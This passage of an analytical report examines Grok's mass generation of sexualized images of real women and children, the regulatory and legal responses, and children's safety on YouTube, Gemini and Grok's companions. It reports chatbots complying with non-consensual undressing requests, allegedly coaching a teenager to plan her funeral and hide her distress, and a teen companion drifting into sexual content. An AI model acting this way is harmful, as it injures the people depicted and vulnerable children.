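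The legal test differs between countries. Australia's eSafety regulator found that the child-related examples it reviewed fell short of the country's legal threshold for CSAM, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). In Britain, possessing an intimate image of a child is a crime even if software made it. Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, Anews reported. His statement doesn't contradict the center's estimate, which would include a picture of a child in a bikini, because he was denying only naked images.

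Musk had sued the center in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was still pending in January. Readers might suspect the center of wanting a large number, so a second estimate is useful. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualized images of women. This estimate is lower than the center's, partly because it leaves out men and is deliberately conservative, but both are in the millions.

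### X's response in January

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January the Grok account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards" and that urgent fixes were under way. The chatbot writes most of that account's posts, so this wasn't necessarily an official admission. Musk had reacted with a laughing emoji on 2 January. The next day he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, but this warning didn't change the tool itself.

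X took its first substantial step on 8 January (9 January by some accounts), when it limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users. The number of pictures fell significantly. Paying users could still ask Grok to undress people, though being easier to identify may deter some of them. Virginia's lawsuit claims that the change simply made generating such images profitable.

On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in bikinis or other revealing clothing. The rule applied worldwide, including to paying users. X and xAI also said they would block users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal, but didn't say which places. Because the block depends on the user's location, it may not protect a woman if someone in another country alters her picture.

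The new limits worked fairly well on the Grok account. It mostly stopped putting women in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. But the separate Grok app and website continued to generate sexual pictures in private.

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok by uploading photographs of themselves in ordinary clothes and asking for sexualized versions, sometimes saying that the person had not consented or that they wanted to humiliate her. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*. It altered pictures even after a reporter had described the subject as a victim of abuse, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The tests show that xAI had left the underlying ability in place and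 that telling Grok about the lack of consent often made no difference. However, they were small and began on the day X announced its new rules. They also took place in private chats, where the worldwide rule didn't apply, so they don't show that X broke its promise about the public account.

In July 2025, xAI had switched off the Grok bot after 16 hours of antisemitic posts. When the surge in sexualized images began, it took more than two weeks to restrict the editing of people, and it never announced a complete halt. Google had stopped Gemini from drawing any people within a week of a much less serious scandal. X may have been slower because the pictures were popular. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that a jump in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, although he didn't mention Grok's images. X also gave up less by charging for the feature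 than it would have by withdrawing it.

### Investigations in Britain and Europe

Ofcom asked X for an explanation on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It acted under the Online Safety Act, which requires services in Britain to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom is investigating whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal images, tried to prevent them and removed them quickly. In February and March, Ofcom planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

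On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and set aside the duties specific to children, without making any finding on them. It did so because X had fixed a fault Ofcom had discovered, which sometimes let unverified accounts reach pornography and was not directly related to the Grok reports. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* described this as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had complied.

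According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator was still gathering evidence in October. If it finds reasonable grounds to think X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January, seven weeks after fining X for other breaches of the act. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A platform must also send the Commission a special assessment before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok and whether it dealt adequately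 with the risks of illegal images and violence against women. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission also extended a 2023 investigation to cover X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok. The image case was still open in early December 2026, when Vergnolle urged the Commission to use it to clarify what platforms must assess.

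Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and Malaysia restored access the same month after X added safeguards. French investigators searched X's Paris office in February as part of a wider criminal inquiry, and prosecutors ordered Musk to answer questions in April.

### The lawsuits and the company's defense

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. The states claim the companies removed or left out standard safeguards to attract users to Grok, then misled people about how safe it was. Virginia says X's announcements in January were deceptive because users could still make sexualized images of real people through Grok's separate app and website. It seeks $2,500 for each willful violation and the return of any unlawful profits. Oregon seeks similar remedies. Both complaints rely heavily on published news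 reports.

New Mexico sued xAI, SpaceX and Elon Musk personally on 1 December (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). The state alleges that the defendants released Grok despite repeated warnings from employees, testers and users, failed to enforce age checks, and trained the system on children's personal data and photographs. It seeks up to $5,000 per willful violation and a permanent court order. If the state can prove that the defendants were warned, its case will be stronger than one based only on Grok's output, because it could show that managers knew of the danger beforehand.

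The companies also face private suits. Three teenagers in Tennessee are suing over sexual images, and their complaint says abusers made some from one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in January over pictures of her. She had said one was based on a photograph taken when she was 14. xAI countersued, saying she had broken its terms of service.

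The company, now called SpaceXSI, responded to Virginia and Oregon by calling sexual content involving minors "abhorrent". It said people had deliberately broken its rules and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had promptly strengthened those safeguards. The statement appears in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

This defense may be true of the most explicit pictures. Copyleaks found that users turned to indirect wording after X blocked some phrases, and Virginia itself says that users shared instructions for getting around Grok's limits. But the defense doesn't explain most of the images. In late December, users could simply ask Grok to put someone in a bikini, and Musk had publicly made such a request. The statement also concerns explicit images of minors and real people, a narrower category than the sexualized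 images that alarmed regulators.

SpaceXSI says it reports offenders to the police. However, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States, said that more than 90% of xAI's were unusable because they lacked key information. In July xAI also sued a user whom it accused of making CSAM with Grok, while facing lawsuits itself over the same kind of material (Techdirt, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, 2026).

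In January, one of Musk's supporters compared blaming Grok to "blaming a pen for writing something bad". Unlike a pen's maker, xAI published what people made with its product and could make it refuse requests, as X's changes on 14 January showed.

### Was it a platform failure or an AI failure?

The AI product failed when Grok generated the pictures. If it had reliably refused to undress real people, X would have had no such pictures from Grok to publish. Having Grok's account post them publicly was a decision about both products, because the chatbot needed access to users' photographs and the social network had to distribute the results.

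Leaving the pictures up was a failure of the platform. In the center's sample, 29% of the sexualized images of children were still accessible on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct address could still view it. X only had to search the posts of its own chatbot, which had published the images from a known account.

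X's older weaknesses, such as the loss of most of its safety engineers and its lack of a tool for detecting pile-ons, made it more likely to be slow to remove abusive pictures. A thread in which strangers take turns asking Grok to undress a woman is a pile-on in which X's own software produces the abusive images. Knowing about these weaknesses would have helped someone in 2024 predict the slow removal, but gave little reason to expect the company to produce such pictures itself, especially as Musk had called removing child abuse material one of X's most important tasks.

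X also had trouble with sexual deepfakes that Grok hadn't made. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem went much further than the chatbot, and that X blocked his organization, AlgorithmWatch, from researching it. According to PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*, investigations by the New York Times and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found child abuse material on X in September 2026, after the company had restricted Grok. So a safer chatbot would have prevented the January scandal without solving X's wider problem.

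Perhaps nobody at X treated the two products as a single risk, and Vergnolle's study helps explain why. X had published three yearly reports under the DSA on the dangers its service created. None assessed Grok, although X had built it into the site. One report described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate.

Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. X might argue that Grok was a separate service and belonged in someone else's report. That argument has some force for the standalone app, but it is much weaker for an account that reads users' posts and replies to them on X.

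An assessment might still have missed this danger. Any report that X completed before December 2025 couldn't have examined the wider release of image editing, which is why the Commission is asking about the special assessment required before a launch. On child protection, X's reports also focused mainly on checking ages and controlling what young users could see. But a child whose parent posts a family photograph may have no account, so age checks would not have protected her from Grok.

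British law treats X and the standalone Grok app differently, though the company had blurred the distinction between them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the law covers a picture that Grok posts on X, because users share it with one another. But it generally doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes in a private conversation without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate how the standalone Grok created illegal images, but it could consider whether xAI was keeping children away from pornography. By October, xAI had stopped British users from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content with the app, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

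The scandal is best described as an AI failure that X's design and weak moderation made much worse. Musk controlled both X and xAI, so neither company could blame an outside supplier. X's safety teams had reportedly warned that the AI tools could be used to make illegal sexual images. The omission from the risk reports is consistent with X knowing of the danger but having no process that forced anyone to act on it.

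### Similar requests to Gemini and Copilot

Rolling Stone reported that people could also misuse Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make similar pictures, but that the scale, severity and visibility of the abuse with Grok were unprecedented. Devdiscourse's *Controversy Over Elon Musk's Grok* (2026) says that in the Reuters tests, ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot declined requests similar to those Grok accepted. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot that refuses a plain request may accept a disguised one.

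Google said in 2024 that it had tried to stop Gemini from producing sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. That statement doesn't show how often Gemini refused in practice, and Rolling Stone's report suggests it didn't always refuse. There is even less evidence on Copilot, because the published comparisons don't mention it and ChatGPT's refusals are only indirect evidence of how Copilot behaves.

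Google and Microsoft also normally show a generated picture only to the person who asked for it. That person can post it elsewhere, but strangers don't automatically see it and ask for something worse. This design difference probably explains much of the difference in scale, even if Grok's weaker refusals also mattered.

Google's record in this affair is less impressive when its app store is included. Google and Apple prohibit apps that create such pictures and have removed similar apps by other developers. Yet by 22 January neither had removed Grok or X, despite an open letter from 28 women's groups and other organizations, and neither answered Engadget's questions. Google had usually acted within days or weeks when its own AI products embarrassed it, but it left another company's chatbot in its store.

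## Protection of children on the platforms and the chatbots

The children in Grok's images may never have used X, but children also use video sites and chatbots themselves. A company therefore has to decide whether to allow child users, how to identify them and what to show them. Google had to make these decisions for YouTube long before it offered Gemini to children.

### Disturbing videos on YouTube

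YouTube has always described its main site as a place for people over 13. It offers younger children YouTube Kids, a separate app with fewer videos and more parental controls. Many young children watched the main site anyway, and YouTube later acknowledged that shared devices had made unsupervised viewing more likely.

By 2017 some channels were putting familiar cartoon characters into violent or vulgar videos, a genre known as "ElsaGate". YouTube's software recommended these videos alongside harmless ones. According to Quartz's *YouTube is cracking down on videos and comments that exploit children*, a child watching a series of Peppa Pig videos might come across one where she drank bleach. SiliconANGLE's *YouTube hikes efforts to stamp out creepy videos aimed at children* (2017) reported that some of the videos also reached YouTube Kids. That was a worse failure, because parents had chosen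 the app to avoid videos like these.

YouTube responded that November, after numerous press reports. Wright (2017) wrote in *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that the company had noticed the trend "in recent months" and had expanded its enforcement over the previous couple of weeks. According to Tubefilter (2017), YouTube closed 50 channels in one week and deleted thousands of videos that had drawn billions of views in total. One of the channels, Toy Freaks, showed a father frightening his daughters and had 8.5 million subscribers. YouTube could act quickly once it decided to, but it is unlikely to have overlooked a channel of that size until then.

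In September 2019 YouTube said it had also recently raised its standards for admitting channels to YouTube Kids, "drastically reducing" their number. It had evidently let in many channels that it later considered unsuitable.

### The 2019 privacy settlement

YouTube made that announcement on the day it settled a case about children's data. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires US online services aimed at children to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Personal information includes persistent identifiers such as cookies, which let a service recognize the same browser on later visits. If a seven-year-old watches toy reviews on Monday and dinosaur cartoons on Tuesday, an advertising system can use a cookie to link the two visits and choose advertisements that suit her interests, without learning her name.

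The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and New York's attorney general alleged that YouTube had collected personal information from viewers of children's channels without asking their parents. Google and YouTube agreed to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York, a total of $170 million. The FTC's share was by far its largest penalty at the time under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

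YouTube had claimed to run a site for a general audience, but the FTC quoted sales presentations in which it told the toymaker Mattel that it was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11". YouTube also told an advertising company that it had no users under 13. Those two statements are hard to reconcile, though no court ruled on the allegations because the companies settled.

The settlement changed how YouTube handles children's videos. Since January 2020, everyone who uploads a video has had to say whether it is "made for kids". YouTube also uses software to find children's videos, but says it overrides a creator's label only if it detects abuse or an error. It treats everyone who watches a "made for kids" video as a child, whatever their age. It limits the data it collects, shows no personalized advertisements and switches off features such as comments, live chat and notifications.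 Internet Matters notes that YouTube can still match advertisements to the video, so a toy review may come with an advertisement for toys.

Under this arrangement, the rules depend on the video, so YouTube doesn't have to find out viewers' ages. But a nine-year-old who watches a car video that its maker aimed at adults doesn't get the protections that come with the label.

Creators also had a reason to leave the label off, because labeled videos lost personalized advertising. The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who dissented, wanted a "technological backstop" to make sure that behavioral advertising to children stopped, according to *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children's Privacy* (2019), by the privacy group EPIC. YouTube's detection software partly met that objection. The company also expected the change to hurt creators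 of children's videos and promised $100 million over three years for new children's programs. Giving up personalized advertising on these videos was a real concession, although EPIC had predicted little change in Google's business model.

### The Australian penalty against X

X's older record on children mostly concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In 2023 Australia's eSafety Commissioner penalized the company for failing to answer questions about how it dealt with this material. The regulator had obtained detailed figures from X about hate speech and staffing, so the company could answer such questions.

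X was penalized for leaving questions unanswered, so the penalty doesn't show how much CSAM was on the platform or how well the company detected it. X has since classed the spread of CSAM as a low risk, but outsiders can't judge that claim without knowing how well its controls work, which is the kind of information a regulator asks for.

### Gemini at home and at school

In 2025 Google opened Gemini to children under 13 through accounts that their parents manage. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested this version and the one for teenagers, and rated both "High Risk" in *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025). Its main complaint was that Google seemed to have taken the adult product and added filters. The filters let through some unsuitable material about sex, drugs and alcohol, and Gemini failed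 to recognize serious symptoms of mental illness. But it told children clearly that it was a computer and not a friend.

Google also offers Gemini to schools. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) gave the version for students from kindergarten through high school the same overall rating. Schools can turn on stricter filters by marking a group of students as under 18, but Gemini then treats a 5-year-old and a 17-year-old the same. In one test, Gemini responded properly to a statement about self-harm but gave dangerous information in its next reply.

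The reviewers praised Google for not using student data for advertising or to train its models. This is a clear improvement on the conduct that led to the YouTube settlement. However, protecting privacy may have made it harder to give students answers suited to their age, since a chatbot can't adjust its answers without that information.

School administrators could retrieve transcripts of students' conversations with Gemini, but they had little ability to monitor the conversations or receive alerts about them. Transcripts help staff who already suspect a problem, but a school with thousands of students can't read them all and needs alerts to know which ones to check. Administrators also couldn't block conversations about mental health while keeping Gemini available for schoolwork.

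The AI features in Google Search did worse. Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search Poses Unacceptable Risk to Kids* (2026) reports on more than 2,600 searches made from accounts set up for users aged 11 and 15. AI Overviews and AI Mode, which lets users hold a conversation with Search, missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts. They sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had closed in 2023. AI Mode also completed all 180 homework assignments the testers gave it. Schools and parents could turn off the Gemini app, but Common Sense Media said they could not turn off these features.

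The institute that ran the search tests gets some of its money from makers of the products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full control over its findings. Its testers deliberately looked for dangerous replies, so the ratings don't measure how often an ordinary child would get one. The ratings are still good evidence that Google's safeguards failed in situations a company should expect when it gives a chatbot to children.

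### The new default in August 2026

Until August 2026, Gemini in Classroom, which adds the chatbot to Google's software for assignments, was on by default only for students aged 18 and over. Google (2026) announced on 4 August that it would open the feature to students of all ages from 10 August. The change applied where a school had already given students access to Gemini or its study tool, Gemini Notebook. Gemini in Classroom stayed off in schools that had turned it off for students.

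Google therefore didn't impose the chatbot on schools that had refused it. But a school might have allowed Gemini for older students' research and not wanted it beside every assignment for younger ones. Torney reports in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that several administrators learned of the change only after it had happened. He adds that Google had announced a similar default for the start of the 2025 school year but didn't carry it out. Six days' notice in midsummer gave schools little time to discuss the change with teachers or parents.

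### Emma Doe v. Google

In November 2026 the parents of a girl in North Carolina sued Google over her use of its AI on a school laptop when she was 13. The court papers call her Emma Doe. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, but she could still use the AI in Google Search, according to Khaleej Times' *Google sued after 13-year-old allegedly used AI search to plan suicide, funeral* (2026).

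Emma first asked Gemini about schoolwork, in the autumn of 2025. By December she was asking about anxiety and depression, according to NDTV's *13-Year-Old Used School Laptop To Plan Suicide With Google Gemini, Lawsuit Claims*. Google released a new model, Gemini 3 Flash, that month. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with the chatbot, according to her lawyers' summary, EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). Her parents allege that it told her she had several severe psychological disorders, discussed suicide with her, helped her plan her funeral and coached her to hide her distress from her family. They also say it never alerted them or the school.

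Another company's monitoring software flagged a document Emma had written but not her conversations. The alert went to a counselor who had left the school nine months earlier. The counselor passed it on, and Emma's parents intervened in time.

No court has tested these allegations. CNA reported that Google spokesman José Castañeda told Reuters the company was reviewing the allegations. He also said it had worked with medical professionals and academic experts on features that direct young people to support. Google also says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm.

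The parents' most serious claim about Google's conduct is that senior executives, including Sundar Pichai, knew the model was dangerous and released it anyway to catch up with competitors. If they prove it, Google will have repeated what it did with Bard, which it launched over a team's written objection. As evidence of the danger, they cite tests by KORA, a nonprofit research group, which found that Gemini 3 Flash scored 33% lower than its predecessor on safety for young people and handled teenagers' mental health crises appropriately only 7% of the time. These results suggest that the model was unsuitable for teenagers, but they don't show what Pichai knew before Google released it.

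The parents must also connect Emma's crisis to the chatbot. They say she had no history of mental illness. But a child who is becoming ill may turn to a chatbot more often, so the timing alone can't establish the cause. The chatbot could also have made an existing illness worse, and Emma should have received better answers than the ones her parents describe even if she was already ill.

### Google turns Gemini off by default

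On 3 November, the day after the parents filed their lawsuit, according to Reuters, Google announced that it would turn Gemini off for K–12 students unless their school turned it on. The lawsuit probably wasn't the main reason. Gulf News' *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* reports that New York and Los Angeles had announced restrictions on AI in schools in September, and that two US senators had written to Google in October to ask why it had made AI features the default. Google said schools had told it they wanted control.

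The new default covers Gemini, Gemini in Classroom, Gemini Notebook and Search. In *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, McNeal (2026) expected the change in 2027, although Google had not set a date. Administrators will be able to turn on each service separately, but they won't be able to turn on Search without its AI features. If a school bans AI, its students will see a message that Search is unavailable.

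Most schools will find it hard to do without a search engine, so many will probably accept the AI. Turning the Gemini app off by default would not have protected Emma, because her school had already blocked it. The change to Search would have protected her only if the school had left Search off altogether. Google plans a second version of school Search that asks students questions and guides them through problems, according to It's FOSS's *Schools That Say No to Google’s AI Will Be Saying Goodbye*. That might reduce cheating, but a student could presumably still bring up her mental health, so its safety would depend on how the model responded.

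Google's vice president for education, Chris Phillips, said that "Search and A.I. are deeply integrated". Yet New York City's schools told AFP that they had already disabled AI Mode on students' Chromebooks and asked Google to disable AI Overviews too. So at least part of the AI can be separated from Search. Google may have good engineering reasons not to maintain a version of Search without AI, but it also gains users by keeping the two together.

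### Grok's companions and age checks

Grok offers companions, animated characters with their own personalities that users can talk to over weeks or months. The best known, Ani, is meant for adults, flirts with users and steers conversations toward sex. Users raise their "relationship level" by spending time with a companion and unlock clothing for it by returning regularly. The app sends notifications inviting them back. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* compares these features to mobile games and online gambling.

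xAI's terms require users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission until they are 18. When Common Sense Media tested Grok in January 2026, the app asked new users for their age but didn't check the answer, and the website didn't ask at all. A teenager could therefore reach the adult companions by giving a false birth date or by using the website.

Teenagers who gave their real age got a more limited version of Grok with a single companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. But in long conversations, Good Rudi began to reply in the adult companions' voices and produce sexual material. Grok also produced sexual and violent content with Kids Mode on. Better age checks alone would not have made Grok safe for teenagers, because the version meant for them was also faulty. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, called Grok "among the worst we've seen" in the organization's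 *Grok AI Chatbot Not Safe for Teens* (2026).

In October 2026 Ofcom reported that xAI had stopped Ani and its other companions from having sexually explicit conversations with users in Britain. xAI had made this change, and had blocked pornographic images from Grok in Britain, after discussions with the regulator. Both restrictions apply to adults as well as children, so they work even if a child lies about her age. YouTube had used the same approach when it began treating everyone who watched a children's video as a child.

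However, the protection applies only in the UK, and Ofcom reported no equivalent change elsewhere. A British teenager might get around it with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. xAI could evidently restrict its companions without much difficulty, so technical limits don't explain why it waited until a regulator pressed it.

### Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft has had no comparable public scandal over children and Copilot. The closest case is Copilot's conversation about suicide with Colin Fraser, an adult. Microsoft blamed that conversation on attempts to bypass its safety systems. That excuse would be weak for a product that teenagers use, because a company should expect them to test its limits.

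Microsoft's draft code bans its models from helping with child abuse. This ban limits what the models may produce, but it doesn't settle how old children should be to use Copilot or when Copilot should alert a parent.

### Who has to recognize a child?

Google's record partly supports the idea that it distributes products widely and restricts them later. YouTube collected data from viewers of children's channels until regulators objected, and it let many channels into YouTube Kids that it later removed. In August, Google turned on Gemini in Classroom for younger students, and in November it announced that Gemini would be off by default for them. But the August change applied only to schools that already allowed Gemini, and the November plan gives schools a strong reason to keep the AI on. In the week of the November announcement, Google sued California over a law against addictive features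 for children under 16, so the new default did not mean that it welcomed restrictions.

A closer resemblance between YouTube and Gemini is that Google leaves much of the work of identifying children to others. On YouTube, creators have to label videos made for kids. In schools, administrators have to mark students as under 18 and choose which services to turn off for them. This lets Google avoid collecting every child's age, but a child's protection can then depend on an administrator noticing a new setting.

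At the end of 2022, someone who knew about the YouTube settlement could have predicted this division of labor. Someone looking at YouTube Kids might instead have predicted that Google would build a separate chatbot for children. Google did offer a version for under-13s, but Common Sense Media's tests suggest it was much closer to the adult product than YouTube Kids was to YouTube.

The case for a pattern of weak age checks at X is less convincing. Ofcom found in 2026 that accounts without verified ages could sometimes reach pornography on X, but this was long after Grok's release. The Australian penalty came earlier but concerned the company's answers about CSAM rather than age checks. These cases show that X and Grok had similar weaknesses at about the same time, but they don't show that X's weaknesses foreshadowed Grok's.

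Weak age checks also don't distinguish Musk's companies very well. YouTube had a minimum age of 13 while promoting itself to toymakers as a way to reach younger children, and Grok checks age by asking the child to enter a birth date, according to Protect Young Eyes, a parents' guide. Grok's erotic companions set it apart more clearly, because they made a false birth date much more dangerous. Gemini K–12 refused sexual and romantic role-play in Common Sense Media's tests, so a student who got past its age settings would at least not have found a companion like Ani.

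## What the companies disclose about platforms and models

The best figures on X's safety staff exist because an Australian regulator could legally demand them. Outsiders usually depend on what a company chooses to publish, which is mostly transparency reports for a platform, and model cards and safety frameworks for an AI model. Research groups have scored both kinds of disclosure, so readers can check whether the companies that were open about their platforms were also open about their AI.

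### Transparency reports

A transparency report is a company's regular count of the decisions it makes about its platform's users. A full report gives how many posts the company removed and accounts it closed under its own rules, how many government demands it received to remove content or hand over data, and how often it complied. Without these counts, people can read the rules but can't tell how the company applies them.

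Google and Microsoft both leave gaps in what they disclose. Google reports fairly fully on the videos that YouTube restricts but publishes little similar information about its other services, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025). By 2022, Microsoft had released its first figures on content restricted under its own rules, and its search engine Bing provided more data on how it moderated advertisements than any other service in the group's survey. Microsoft has since stopped updating its figures on advertising enforcement, and its report on the main human rights issues in its business dates from 2017.

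Before Musk bought it, Twitter published more data than any of its peers on how it enforced its rules for users' posts, according to *Key Findings from the 2022 RDR Big Tech Scorecard* (Abrougui, Dheere and colleagues, 2022). It published no such data for advertisements. Under Musk, the company went two years without publishing a full report, until September 2024. In April 2023 it posted a short overview of the content it had restricted in the first half of 2022 and said it would review its approach to reporting. It also took down many of the reports from before the purchase, which made it harder to compare the new management with the old.

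During the gap, X complied with government demands more often. In the six months after the purchase, it fully complied with 80% of demands for censorship or user data, up from 50% in the preceding year, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *X*, a profile of the company. This doesn't necessarily mean X became more willing to comply, because governments could, for example, have sent narrower or better-founded demands. Regular reports with figures for each country would have helped outsiders judge the cause.

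Researchers can check what a company says about itself if they have access to the underlying posts or videos. Neither X nor Google has made this easy. AlgorithmWatch says X blocked it from studying sexualized images on the site, and the European Commission has fined X partly for withholding data from researchers. YouTube wouldn't tell researchers which videos it had demoted, so they had to guess.

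### Scores before and after Musk's purchase

Ranking Digital Rights, a research program, has scored technology companies since 2015. Its researchers read each company's published policies and reports and look for more than 300 specific disclosures on governance, freedom of expression and privacy. They score each service separately, then average the scores with equal weight. YouTube therefore counts no more toward Google's score than a service with far fewer users, and its relatively good reporting can't make up for missing disclosures about Google's other services.

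The scores measure openness, not good conduct. A company that closed thousands of accounts unfairly would get credit for publishing the number, while one that closed accounts fairly but published nothing would not. In 2025, for example, well after X had lost half of its directly employed moderators, it still had the second-highest score of 14 companies for transparency about enforcing its rules, because its written policies remained detailed.

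Twitter led the 2022 ranking with 56 points out of 100, ahead of Microsoft with 50 and Google's parent, Alphabet, with 47. In the next edition, in 2025, Microsoft still had 50 points, Alphabet had 49 and X had 40, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Data Explorer*. X had fallen from first place to seventh, which the organization's *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025) calls the largest drop in the ranking's history.

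The 16-point difference slightly overstates the fall, because the researchers later re-marked a few of the 2022 answers. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022*, which accounts for this, puts the fall at 14.62 points. The researchers used the same questions and methods in both editions, so a stricter test can't explain the fall.

X lost points mainly for its governance and the missing reports. Musk dissolved the board of directors, and the company stopped disclosing any senior oversight of how its decisions affected free expression or privacy. Going private may explain some of this, since TikTok's owner ByteDance, the other privately held company in the ranking, also did poorly on governance. But Musk chose to take Twitter private, and private ownership didn't require X to stop publishing its moderation figures.

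The ranking also reflects a time when X was disclosing unusually little. The researchers considered only policies in force on 1 August 2024, so the report that X published the following month did not count. X has since become part of a listed company again, and the next edition could show whether its governance disclosures recover.

Twitter's lead was fairly recent. In 2017 Alphabet scored 65, Microsoft 62 and Twitter only 48. The order changed in 2020, when the researchers added questions about algorithms and targeted advertising. Alphabet's score fell by 13 points that year and Microsoft's by 12, while Twitter's fell by only two. A company's rank therefore depends a good deal on what the researchers ask. The gap of one to three points between Google and Microsoft is too small to mean much, but X's score fell by far more than scores usually change between editions with the same questions.

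Ranking Digital Rights warned in its press release for the *2022 Big Tech Scorecard* (2022), published just after Twitter accepted Musk's offer, that the purchase might threaten the company's progress. The word "might" makes this too hedged to count as a firm forecast. Still, it was not an obvious guess, because Musk was promising to open up Twitter's algorithms, which would have made the company more transparent. But he also wanted less content moderation, and the researchers suspected that Twitter's efforts to govern speech had helped bring on his takeover.

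### Documents for the newest models

Google published a long safety report on its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, but in the model card it said only that hostile testing had met the required thresholds. It left out what readers most need, the test results and the thresholds themselves. Suppose a model gave dangerous help in three of 100 hostile tests and the company's limit was five. Readers who had those numbers could ask whether five was a sensible limit and whether 100 tests were enough. If the company reports only that the model passed, they have to trust its judgment on both.

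xAI did publish results for Grok 4.7, reporting record scores on two sets of malicious requests. Such scores mean less if the model was trained on the same or very similar requests, because it may have learned to refuse those but not others like them. No developer in a 2025 survey of AI transparency adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

Microsoft's most detailed recent document is its draft code of conduct for the in-house MAI models, but the company hasn't trained any current model on it. Copilot's customers still rely mainly on documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those documents describe each model as its maker tested it, without the access to a customer's files and e-mail that the model has in Copilot.

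### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 disclosures about their foundation models, the general-purpose models on which chatbots and other products run. It is the third edition of the index. Of the disclosures, 34 cover how the model is made, including its training data and energy use. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release, including whether the developer tested its risks beforehand and published the results at the time of release. The other 36 cover use after release, such as the system prompt and reports of misuse.

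Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* gave companies an average transparency score of about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had also raised their standards. xAI, assessed on Grok 3, tied for last place with 14. Google, assessed on Gemini 2.5, was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36, and its score had fallen six points since the previous year.

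xAI's failure to submit its own report can't account for all of its low score. Google submitted a report, whereas the researchers had to collect the information about Grok themselves, with some help from an AI agent. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the ranking partly reflects the effort companies put into reporting. But the researchers also prepared the reports for Anthropic, which still placed in the middle group, and for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which scored 32 and 26.

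Google disclosed little about how it builds its models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies, including Google and xAI, no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Neither Google nor xAI disclosed the energy or water it used or the carbon it emitted in building its model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Google's advantage over xAI came from its disclosures on other subjects.

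Wan and colleagues also offer an explanation for Google's middling score that has nothing to do with YouTube. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that they scored all finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The three companies with the highest scores sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing departments may well demand more documents than the public does. (One of the lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.)

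### The AI Safety Index

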